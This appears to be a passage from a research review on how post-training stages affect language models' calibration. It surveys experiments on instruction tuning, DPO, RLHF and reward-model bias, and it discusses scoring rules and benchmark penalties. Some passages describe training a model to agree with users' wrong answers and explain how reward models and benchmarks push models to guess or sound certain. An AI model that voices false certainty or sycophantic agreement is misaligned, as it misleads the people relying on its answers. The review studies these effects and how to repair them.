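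*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small post-trained models (3 to 9 billion parameters) that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than their stated confidence does.

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of reading confidence from a finished model, which doesn't show whether post-training improved its stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones, asking each model to state its confidence, as a percentage, in each of four answer options in turn. The average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models with the chat template. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that says 90% to everything gets an ECE of 0.65. Both averages are therefore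 much higher than they would be for the models' chosen answers alone, but they show that post-training made stated confidence less well calibrated.

### An answer presented as the model's own

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models a question and an answer, putting the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The models gave the same answer higher confidence when it was in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the average difference was 18 points when models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". It was 16 points for P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

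This is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would predict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. On MMLU, however, they placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have chosen most of "its own" answers. The effect there comes from how the answer is presented. It also appeared on open-ended questions, where the options weren't listed.

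The prompts differed in position and also in wording, with one referring to "your answer" and the other to "the answer" when asking for the model's confidence. Kim and Kang's results show how much small changes in instructions can affect token confidence. When they supplied answers without attributing them to anyone, stated confidence was still biased towards the model's own wrong answers and barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, so the label can't be the whole explanation.

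Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer to the user's turn before asking for its confidence. This lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on MMLU, depending on the method, without retraining. But most of the answers in that test were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence will tend to reduce ECE. Even after the change, the confidences for the four options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, although only one option can be right.

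### Is calibration lost or hidden?

Post-training might destroy a model's information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong, or it might only distort how the model expresses that information. A low ECE after correction doesn't show which happened, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can also have an ECE of zero.

The Brier score is more informative here, and it suggests that GPT-4o kept much of the information about which of its answers were right. Its uncorrected ECE on the medical questions was 21%. If this was all overconfidence, GPT-4o was right on at most 79% of them, and giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a Brier score of at least 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17. After correction, its score was 0.15. The base models contributed only a single temperature, which can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so that information must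 already have been in GPT-4o's token probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for multiple-choice questions.

Luo and colleagues' results for successive versions of one model support the same conclusion. They tested the Llama-3.1-8B models that the research institute Ai2 had released after each stage of post-training on the medical questions.

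| Training so far | ECE before correction | ECE after DACA | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| + DPO | 25.1% | 5.4% | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| + reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 25.2% | 6.0% | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised the error by 10 points, but after correction the Brier scores were nearly the same at all three stages. On this test, preference training seems to have changed the scale of the confidences but destroyed little or no information. The table doesn't include the base model, so it can't show whether instruction tuning had already destroyed some.

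The evidence is weaker for the confidence that models state to users. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence depends both on whether a model has information about its own uncertainty and on whether it puts that information into words accurately. The small models that nearly always state maximum confidence fail to put it into words, since their token probabilities still contain some of that information. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that in multi-turn conversations P(True) ranked correct answers well, while changes in stated confidence came mostly from one model and followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

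So for short factual answers, much of the calibration that seems lost is probably still present in the token probabilities, but hidden. That may not hold for long answers or extended reasoning, where these studies provide little or no evidence and even base models can be poorly calibrated.

Successfully correcting a model's calibration also doesn't show why it was miscalibrated. In 2017, Guo and colleagues corrected an image classifier with a single temperature, although no human had rated its answers. Correcting GPT-4o likewise required no knowledge of how OpenAI had trained it.

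## Controlled training runs: which stage does the damage

To find out whether RLHF itself damages calibration, researchers have to start from one model, add one training stage at a time and measure calibration after each. Suppose a base model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 and the finished assistant has 0.20. If the ECE was already 0.19 after instruction tuning, RLHF added only 0.01, but if it was 0.06, RLHF caused nearly all of the increase. Researchers who compared only the base model and the finished assistant couldn't tell these two cases apart.

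### Instruction tuning and RLHF on one LLaMA model

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), Zhu, Xu and colleagues tracked calibration from pre-training to RLHF. For pre-training they used Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. Calibration generally improved with model size and longer training. On MMLU, the Pythia models did little better than guessing, but ECE still fell with size because the larger models were less confident. A model that can only guess among four options is calibrated if it gives each one 25%.

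For the later stages, they started from LLaMA-7B and trained it for three passes over one of two instruction datasets, Alpaca or OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 examples that GPT-3 generated from 175 human-written tasks. Thousands of volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant conversations, and the team used 11,000 of those conversations. When comparing the two datasets, they cut both to the same size. They either updated all of the model's weights or used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones.

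For RLHF, they trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers from three language models, then ran proximal policy optimization on the Alpaca-trained model for three passes. They measured token confidence on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes made it worse still. Updating all the weights on Alpaca did the most harm. LoRA limited the damage, and further passes with it often raised ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, a single pass on OpenAssistant, or on Alpaca with LoRA, improved calibration over the original LLaMA. Accuracy stayed roughly level. Zhu and colleagues present the ECE values for these stages in a bar chart without printed numbers, so readers can compare only the direction and rough size of the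 changes.

Instruction tuning uses a logarithmic loss, which is a proper scoring rule, but it only rewards calibration to the training data, as in He and colleagues' experiment with duplicate questions. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of some type of question and B on the other 40%, but the model that writes the training examples always picks A. The best-scoring model then gives A a probability of 100%. Repeating a small dataset has a similar effect, because a model that has memorised the one answer to each question scores best by being certain of it.

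Zhu and colleagues attribute Alpaca's greater harm to its lack of variety. When they mapped the answers by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were more evenly spread. But they didn't test the effect of variety separately, so the cause could also be that a machine wrote Alpaca and people wrote OpenAssistant.

The RLHF stage added no clear harm, and more passes of it didn't make calibration worse. This is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless than it seems. The team ran RLHF with LoRA, which had limited the damage during instruction tuning, so the comparison between the two stages was uneven. RLHF also started from a model trained on the more harmful dataset, which may have left less room for further damage. GPT-4 supplied the rankings, so any preference human raters have for confident answers could affect training only if GPT-4 imitated it. The experiment also tested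 only one small model and measured only token confidence, while Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence rises after RLHF.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 cover all of post-training together, so they do not contradict this result, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite them for the claim that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for everything that separates a base model from its released assistant, including any preference training, so they only seem to confirm Zhu's finding when they call it the main driver of miscalibration.

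### A reward for agreeing with the user

To test whether training a model to please the user damages its calibration, Sahoo compared three copies of Qwen3-8B. The first received no further training, and the second was trained on the correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. The third was rewarded for agreeing when the user proposed a wrong answer to the same questions. Its training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several replies to each prompt (four here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

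A reply earned 1 point if it contained the wrong answer or a word of agreement such as "right", and lost 1 point if it contained a word of disagreement such as "wrong" or "actually". A reply that met both conditions lost 1 point, and one that met neither earned 0.2. A second reward, worth up to half a point, counted expressions of certainty such as "definitely".

This rule measures agreement poorly. If the user's wrong answer is Keanu Reeves, the reply "It isn't Keanu Reeves, it's Edgar Degas" earns the full point, because it contains the name and none of the listed words of disagreement.

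On 1,000 MMLU questions, the untouched copy had an ECE of 0.097 and an accuracy of 55.6%. The copy trained on correct answers had 0.099 and 53.9%, and the copy rewarded for agreeing had 0.103 and 54.9%. If training had made no difference, an ECE gap as large as the one between the untouched copy and the copy rewarded for agreeing would appear in about 38% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval around each ECE is about 0.05 wide, roughly eight times that gap. The experiment therefore found no reliable effect, and the "calibration collapse" in Sahoo's title refers to where the trend might lead.

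The experiment also doesn't show that sycophancy leaves calibration intact, because the training may not have made the model sycophantic. Sahoo infers from a rising training loss that the model changed. The paper calls the starting weights "raw pretrained", but the checkpoint it names is Qwen's post-trained release. Before Sahoo's training began, that model corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations.

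Sahoo then recalibrated all three copies with matrix scaling, which adjusts the four options' log probabilities with 20 fitted numbers instead of a single temperature, so it can change which option is most likely. After fitting on 200 questions, ECE on the other 800 fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the copy rewarded for agreeing, while the copy trained on correct answers ended at 0.037. Sahoo interprets this 0.005 gap as damage that recalibration couldn't remove. But the untouched copy ended at 0.060, so by the same reasoning it would be the most damaged.

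### Checkpoints from base model to verifiable rewards

Luo and colleagues had tested Ai2's Tülu 3 checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, but not the base model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, included the base model and asked all four versions 22,267 trivia questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and counted the answers with at least 95% confidence. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

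| Training so far | Answers with at least 95% confidence | Share of these that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 4% |
| + instruction tuning | 14.4% | 8% |
| + Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) | 24.1% | 12% |
| + reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 28.4% | 13% |

A calibrated model would get at most 5% of the answers it gives with over 95% confidence wrong, and only the base model meets that standard. Each stage made the problem worse, with instruction tuning and DPO contributing about equally. Huang and colleagues stress that confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but much of that growth comes from more answers passing 95% confidence, since confident right answers nearly quadrupled too. Instruction tuning did this damage even with the roughly 940,000 examples in the Tülu 3 dataset, which suggests that a large dataset alone doesn't prevent it.

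How a model phrases its answers affects this measure. An instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model, because it answered in whole sentences and confidence averaged over many words seldom reaches 95%. At a threshold of 80%, it made more than the base model. The Tülu 3 versions all gave answers of about three tokens, so this problem hardly affects the table.

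The paper's tables also contradict one another. One shows Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training, while another shows it rising from about 36% to 48% on the same questions. Until someone repeats the measurements, the Tülu 3 figures are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its exact size.

A further experiment trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the same preference data. ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth. About a third of the increase came from a 4.7-point fall in accuracy, and the rest came from higher confidence. The first-pass figures are identical to those in another table for the model without DPO, so they can't show what the first pass did.

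The DPO loss helps explain why repetition matters. For one pair of answers it is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \text{with slope } -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) and Δ measures how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The slope is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues present this as a result about facts the model doesn't know, but it holds for any pair that has only one recorded preference. If the data instead recorded that 70% of raters preferred the first answer and 30% the second, the loss would be lowest at Δ = ln(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 0.85/β.

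### When instruction tuning repairs calibration

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, got the opposite result from supervised training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with supervised training, GRPO and DPO on identical data. For classification tasks, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the allowed answers. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Average ECE over seven tasks fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after supervised training, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

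The training data explain much of the difference from Zhu's result. They covered all seven test tasks and included the question of whether the model's own answer was correct, whereas Zhu's training data were general instructions. The logarithmic loss therefore rewarded calibration on the same judgements that the test measured.

ECE fell after both GRPO and DPO, to 0.135 and 0.117, although Xie and colleagues write that both degraded the reliability of confidence. They attribute the drop in ECE to accuracy, which rose by 2.4 points under GRPO and 3.1 under DPO. With confidence held fixed, those gains would account for most of the drop under GRPO and about two thirds of it under DPO. AUROC barely changed under GRPO and fell to 0.785 under DPO. That fall comes almost entirely from the easy GSM8K problems, where the model made few errors to distinguish from its right answers. The starting model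 had already been through reinforcement learning, so these runs don't show how the first round affects calibration.

ECE can also fall while a model's stated confidence rises. Damani and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with a plain right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), this model's post-training had already included instruction tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards. The new training raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 16.4% to 61.7% and average stated confidence from about 95% to almost 100%. ECE fell from 0.79 to 0.38, the value a model with 61.7% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On other tasks, where accuracy rose by only three points, ECE stayed at 0.48.

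The table lists the changes in ECE, including those Luo and colleagues measured on Tülu 3. The last row comes from *TUR-DPO* (2026), which took confidence from outside verifiers and judges where these were available.

| Experiment | Training added | Kind of confidence | ECE before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | DPO | Token | 0.149 → 0.251 | +0.102 |
| Luo and colleagues, Tülu 3 8B | Verifiable rewards | Token | 0.251 → 0.252 | +0.001 |
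| Huang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | DPO, passes 2 to 10 | Token, averaged over the answer | 0.282 → 0.410 | +0.128 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Supervised training on the test tasks | Answer options or yes/no check | 0.163 → 0.034 | −0.129 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | GRPO | Answer options or yes/no check | 0.163 → 0.135 | −0.028 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | DPO | Answer options or yes/no check | 0.163 → 0.117 | −0.046 |
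| Sahoo, Qwen3-8B | GRPO for agreement | Token | 0.097 → 0.103 | +0.006 |
| Damani and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | Verifiable rewards, trained task | Stated | 0.79 → 0.38 | −0.41 |
| Damani and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | Verifiable rewards, other tasks | Stated | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.00 |
| *TUR-DPO* | DPO | Verifiers and judges | 0.112 → 0.101 | −0.011 |

### What can be attributed to each stage

Instruction tuning can damage the calibration of a model's token confidence before any training on preference data. Evidence for this comes from Zhu's runs, the Tülu 3 checkpoints, and He and colleagues' experiment with duplicate questions. But the harm depends on the data and the number of passes over it, and supervised training on correct answers to the right kind of question can repair calibration.

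The best evidence that preference training does harm concerns DPO. Luo's comparison isolates that stage and shows a rise of ten points, though recalibration removed most of it. The evidence is weaker for the original form of RLHF, which uses a separate reward model trained on human comparisons. Zhu's run is the closest test of it here and showed little harm, but it used GPT-4's rankings and light training. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained on human comparisons, but they didn't measure how much of its overconfidence came from each stage.

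Training with verifiable rewards barely raised Tülu 3's ECE on multiple-choice medical questions but increased its confident errors on open trivia questions. The OLMo 2 result concerns stated confidence, which had little room left to rise. Measuring token confidence rather than stated confidence can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same kind of training, and so can measuring token confidence at different moments.

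Li, Du and colleagues (2026) show this with mathematics problems in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same problems, one by imitating a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers. They then predicted which problems each model would solve from the sharpness of its next-token probabilities before it began reasoning. AUROC was 0.59 for the starting model, 0.53 after imitation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. Although 0.32 is worse than guessing, which gives 0.5, the confidences are still informative because reversing their ranking would give 0.68.

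The ranking of the models changed when confidence was measured after the reasoning. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took a vote among only the most confident 10%. Compared with a vote among all solutions, this raised the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning from 57.4% to 62.8% and lowered that of the imitation-trained model from 59.8% to 54.4%. The first test compares confidence across problems, while this one compares it across solutions to the same problem. The same training can therefore make confidence misleading for deciding which problems need help but useful for choosing among finished solutions.

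## Do raters, reward models and benchmarks favour confident answers?

Optimisation can sharpen a model's token probabilities even if the raters have no bias. Stated confidence and hedging may change more directly because they are part of the text being judged. A rater, reward model or benchmark that favours confident-sounding answers would train the model to sound confident. Testing this explanation requires evidence that such a preference exists and that removing it changes the trained model.

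### How people respond to doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues used a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Twenty-five participants saw only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They relied on plain openings, such as "The answer is", as often as on confident ones. Readers therefore treat unhedged answers as confident, so a model can mislead them without explicitly expressing certainty.

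In a longer version, new groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When the agent hedged only its wrong answers, players chose correctly 97% of the time. When it gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the agent's wording was by then reliable. Five needless hedges did no lasting harm, as players' accuracy rose from 66% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude careless ones, which probably raises all of these scores.

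Longer text also increases trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanations how likely its answers were to be right. With ordinary explanations, participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, while the models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models had information about their own errors that their text didn't convey.

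For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the explanation's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and length. Each step up in expressed confidence raised trust (Bayes factors above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times as likely if wording matters as if it doesn't). Longer explanations also raised trust, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence giving only the answer and the confidence). Rewarding length may therefore also reward seeming reliable.

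When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accurate hedges are therefore useful to readers. But these experiments measured trust, and someone can trust a hedged answer less and still prefer it to a confident one.

### What raters prefer

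Zhou and colleagues searched four datasets of comparisons used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, looking for hedges and expressions of certainty. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, texts with neither did a little better than texts with hedges or texts with expressions of certainty. The raters were therefore biased against hedging, but not in favour of emphatic certainty.

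The bias against hedging is small, and part of it may be justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time. If hedged texts were also wrong more often in the comparisons, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected them more often too. The datasets don't show whether raters rejected these texts for being hedged or for being wrong.

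Even a small bias can matter after training. The counts imply that hedged texts won about 47% of their comparisons. If hedging alone caused this, the reward penalty for hedging under the Bradley–Terry formula would be ln(53/47), or about 0.12. Training with a KL coefficient of β = 0.1 would then cut the odds of a hedge by about 70%.

The OpenAssistant reward model had a much stronger preference than the raters. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capitals with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 means a plain reply beats a hedged one 99.7% of the time. Short replies about capitals aren't typical of the training data, so this may overstate the reward model's bias in ordinary use. But the order of the scores suggests how a model could become overconfident without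 any reward for emphatic words. Training would teach it to leave out hedges, and readers take plain text as certain.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* examined the effect of tone on raters more directly by changing the instructions given to five language models. One hidden instruction asked for authoritative, persuasive answers and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors, and the paper's authors carefully checked a subset. The table excludes refusals.

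| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the authors marked one |
|---|---|---|
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, but the authors found the fewest there. If the authors divided their sample evenly, they checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their three figures are imprecise. They also knew what the study was about. Still, the crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the authoritative answers, and a reward based on their marks would have favoured the wrong tone.

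*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also reports a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. It is unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores, since better answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction lowered quality scores, but it also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, which may explain part of the drop. At the same quality score, Llama 2 Chat, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that hadn't. The paper calls this finding preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways.

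Readers can also like an answer because it agrees with them. According to the same paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that optimising for human preferences can make a model more sycophantic and less truthful. A model that adjusts to the user's beliefs would probably sound sure when the user is sure, and back down from a correct answer when the user doubts it. Training for agreement could therefore make a model overconfident or underconfident, although Sahoo's attempt to train a model this way had no reliable effect on its calibration.

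Asking raters how sure they are would not solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved text or a model's explanation. When they were wrong, their average confidence was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The same answer with two confidence scores

Reward models are easier to test than people, because researchers can change a single line of an answer and score it again. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as preferred and the other as rejected. They added an instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random number to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the reward models' scores in four ways.

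| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred answer against rejected answer, no confidence attached | The preferred answer usually scored higher |
| Preferred answer with low confidence against rejected answer with high confidence | The rejected answer won much more often than before |
| The same preferred answer with high and low confidence | High confidence usually scored higher |
| The same rejected answer with high and low confidence | High confidence usually scored higher |

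The last comparison is the most informative, because favouring high confidence is sensible for a good answer, but a reward model that encourages calibration should favour low confidence for a bad one. All the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested tended to favour high confidence, to varying degrees, though less so without the instruction about confidence. However, a rejected answer isn't always false. It may have been rejected for being less complete, in which case high confidence could be appropriate.

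The test also doesn't show where the preference came from. Leng and colleagues note that reward models' training data rarely include confidence scores, so the models had little chance to learn from human judgements of them. The models may have generalised from raters' dislike of hedges, or treated "Confidence: 1" as a sign of a poor answer.

Leng and colleagues tested whether trained language models show the same tendency. They compared two released models, one trained using proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the other using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with their versions before preference training. Both released models gave the highest confidence scores to more of their answers than the earlier versions did.

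### Two ways to repair the reward

Leng and colleagues then tried to remove the preference for high confidence. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. It takes each preferred answer c and rejected answer d, attaches high and low confidence to both, and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\big(R(c, \text{high}) - R(c, \text{low})\big) - \ln \sigma\big(R(d, \text{low}) - R(d, \text{high})\big)$$

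where R is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}). The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a preferred answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. Nobody has to look up the correct answers, because the existing preference labels stand in for them.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation of the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores the rest, and adjusts the score:

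$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of earlier scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2 in the main experiments. If the running average is 2, a good answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 4 with full confidence and 2 with none. A poor answer that scores 1 gets 0 with full confidence and 2 with none.

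Both methods correct the direction of the incentive, but neither is a proper scoring rule, so the true probability isn't the best number to state. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the best choice is full confidence whenever the model's expected score is above average, and zero confidence otherwise. PPO-M has the flaw of pairwise comparisons described in the theory section. If the reward model can't distinguish answers in the preferred group from the others, high confidence gets more reward whenever an answer has a better than even chance of being in that group. An answer with a 60% chance therefore still gets more reward with a confidence of 9 than with a confidence of 2.

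The experiments started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Besides ordinary PPO, they included a control that used the original reward model but, like PPO-M, asked for a stated confidence in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first. The last column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

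| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average stated confidence (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 93% |
| + ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 94% |
| + PPO with confidence prompts (control) | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 100% |
| + PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 89% |
| + PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 82% |

Both repairs lowered ECE without a significant loss of accuracy. But AUROC was no higher than before reinforcement learning, so on this test the models mainly became less confident overall and were no better at recognising their errors. On the six tests with direct answers, AUROC for the two repaired Llama models ranged from 0.49 to 0.61.

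The best-known result comes from GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, where the model reasoned before answering. Leng and colleagues report that PPO-M lowered Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points, an accuracy gain that matches a comparison with the control. If the model's confidence had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would have lowered ECE by about 2.7 points.

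The repairs reduced general ability only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, Llama3-8B scored 14.6 after ordinary PPO, 14.1 after PPO-M and 13.7 after PPO-C. A weaker correction in PPO-C (w = 0.5) kept the score at 14.7 but left ECE on CommonsenseQA at 0.155, so developers face some trade-off between general ability and calibration.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M terms to the DPO loss. For Mistral-7B, this lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.177 to 0.051. Further DPO training on the same answer pairs without these terms lowered it to 0.116, about half as large a drop. On GSM8K with reasoning, adding the terms raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72, while the extra DPO training alone raised it to 0.60. The AUROC gain is better evidence than the drop in ECE that the model learned to give its wrong answers lower confidence.

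### What a successful repair says about the cause

As with the temperature corrections described earlier, the lower ECE after PPO-C is on its own weak evidence about what caused the overconfidence, because any change that makes an overconfident model less confident will lower its ECE.

The comparison between PPO-M and the control is stronger because both runs used the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, and differed only in how the reward model responded to stated confidence. With the original reward model, Llama3-8B's stated confidence appears to have risen to nearly 100% on all six tests with direct answers. On GSM8K, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 and its ECE was what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. With the retrained reward model, confidence and ECE were lower on all six tests. This is good evidence that a biased reward model can raise stated confidence, and that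 correcting the bias reduces the effect.

This bias doesn't necessarily cause most of the overconfidence in ordinary RLHF. The instruction-tuned Llama model was already about 21 points overconfident on CommonsenseQA before any reward model was used. Ordinary PPO, whose training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, raised the estimated average confidence by less than 2 points on each of the six tests. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but Llama's ECE fell on four of these tests because accuracy rose more than confidence. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six tests, by less than 2 points each time. The bias harmed calibration most when the training prompts asked for confidence scores and the reward model could favour high ones.

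Combining PPO-M with PPO-C also worked worse than using either alone. On CommonsenseQA, the combination had an ECE of 0.177, slightly higher than ordinary PPO's. If both methods only removed the same cause of poor calibration, adding the second should have done little harm, so their success probably also depends on details of the training.

### When a benchmark makes guessing the best choice

Benchmarks can encourage false confidence even when no human judges the tone of an answer. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess never lowers the score and sometimes raises it, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. Developers who train and select models for such scores reward guessing.

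Kalai and colleagues propose making confident errors cost more than abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

$$p - c\,(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

The table applies this to 100 questions with four options each. Two models know the answers to 60 of them. One guesses blindly on the remaining 40 and gets 10 right, while the other says "I don't know".

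| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |

On hard tests, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer can make abstaining score higher than answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% of Humanity's Last Exam right, the highest accuracy in the February 2026 results described earlier. If it attempted every question, its score with this penalty would be about −8 per 100 questions, compared with 0 for abstaining on the whole exam.

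One objection to this remedy is that a model can use the penalty to decide when to abstain only if it can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. A model that estimates its chance at 93% will still answer under a penalty of 3, even if its real chance is 8%. The penalty could change this behaviour only if it were part of training, or at least influenced which models developers select.

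The right penalty for a wrong answer also depends on the use. Someone looking for ideas may welcome an answer with a 30% chance of being right, while a nurse checking a dose needs far more certainty. A benchmark with a single penalty favours the same level of caution for every use. It could instead vary the penalty and state it in each question, so that a model has to adjust its caution to match.

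A single threshold also tests very little of a model's calibration. With a penalty of 3, a model gets the same score whether it is 76% or 99% sure of an answer, because it should answer in both cases. Averaging over all thresholds fixes this. For a threshold t, let a right answer earn 1 − t and a wrong one lose t, which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p is above t. A model with stated confidence q answers whenever t is below q. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

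$$\int_0^q (o - t)\, dt = oq - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\, o - (q - o)^2 \,\right]$$

This is half of the "correct minus squared error" reward from the theory section. A model would therefore score best on a benchmark that covered every threshold by reporting its confidence honestly, while on a benchmark with a single threshold it only needs to be on the correct side of that threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call for separate calibration scores and consider a penalty compatible with them.

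Right-or-wrong scoring explains why a model would guess rather than say "I don't know", but not why it would sound confident when it guesses. "Probably Nouakchott, but I'm only 30% sure" gets the same score as "Definitely Nouakchott", so training on such scores alone doesn't push a model to leave out its uncertainty. If the model leaves it out anyway, the cause must be something else, such as a reward model that penalises hedging or training examples that contain none.

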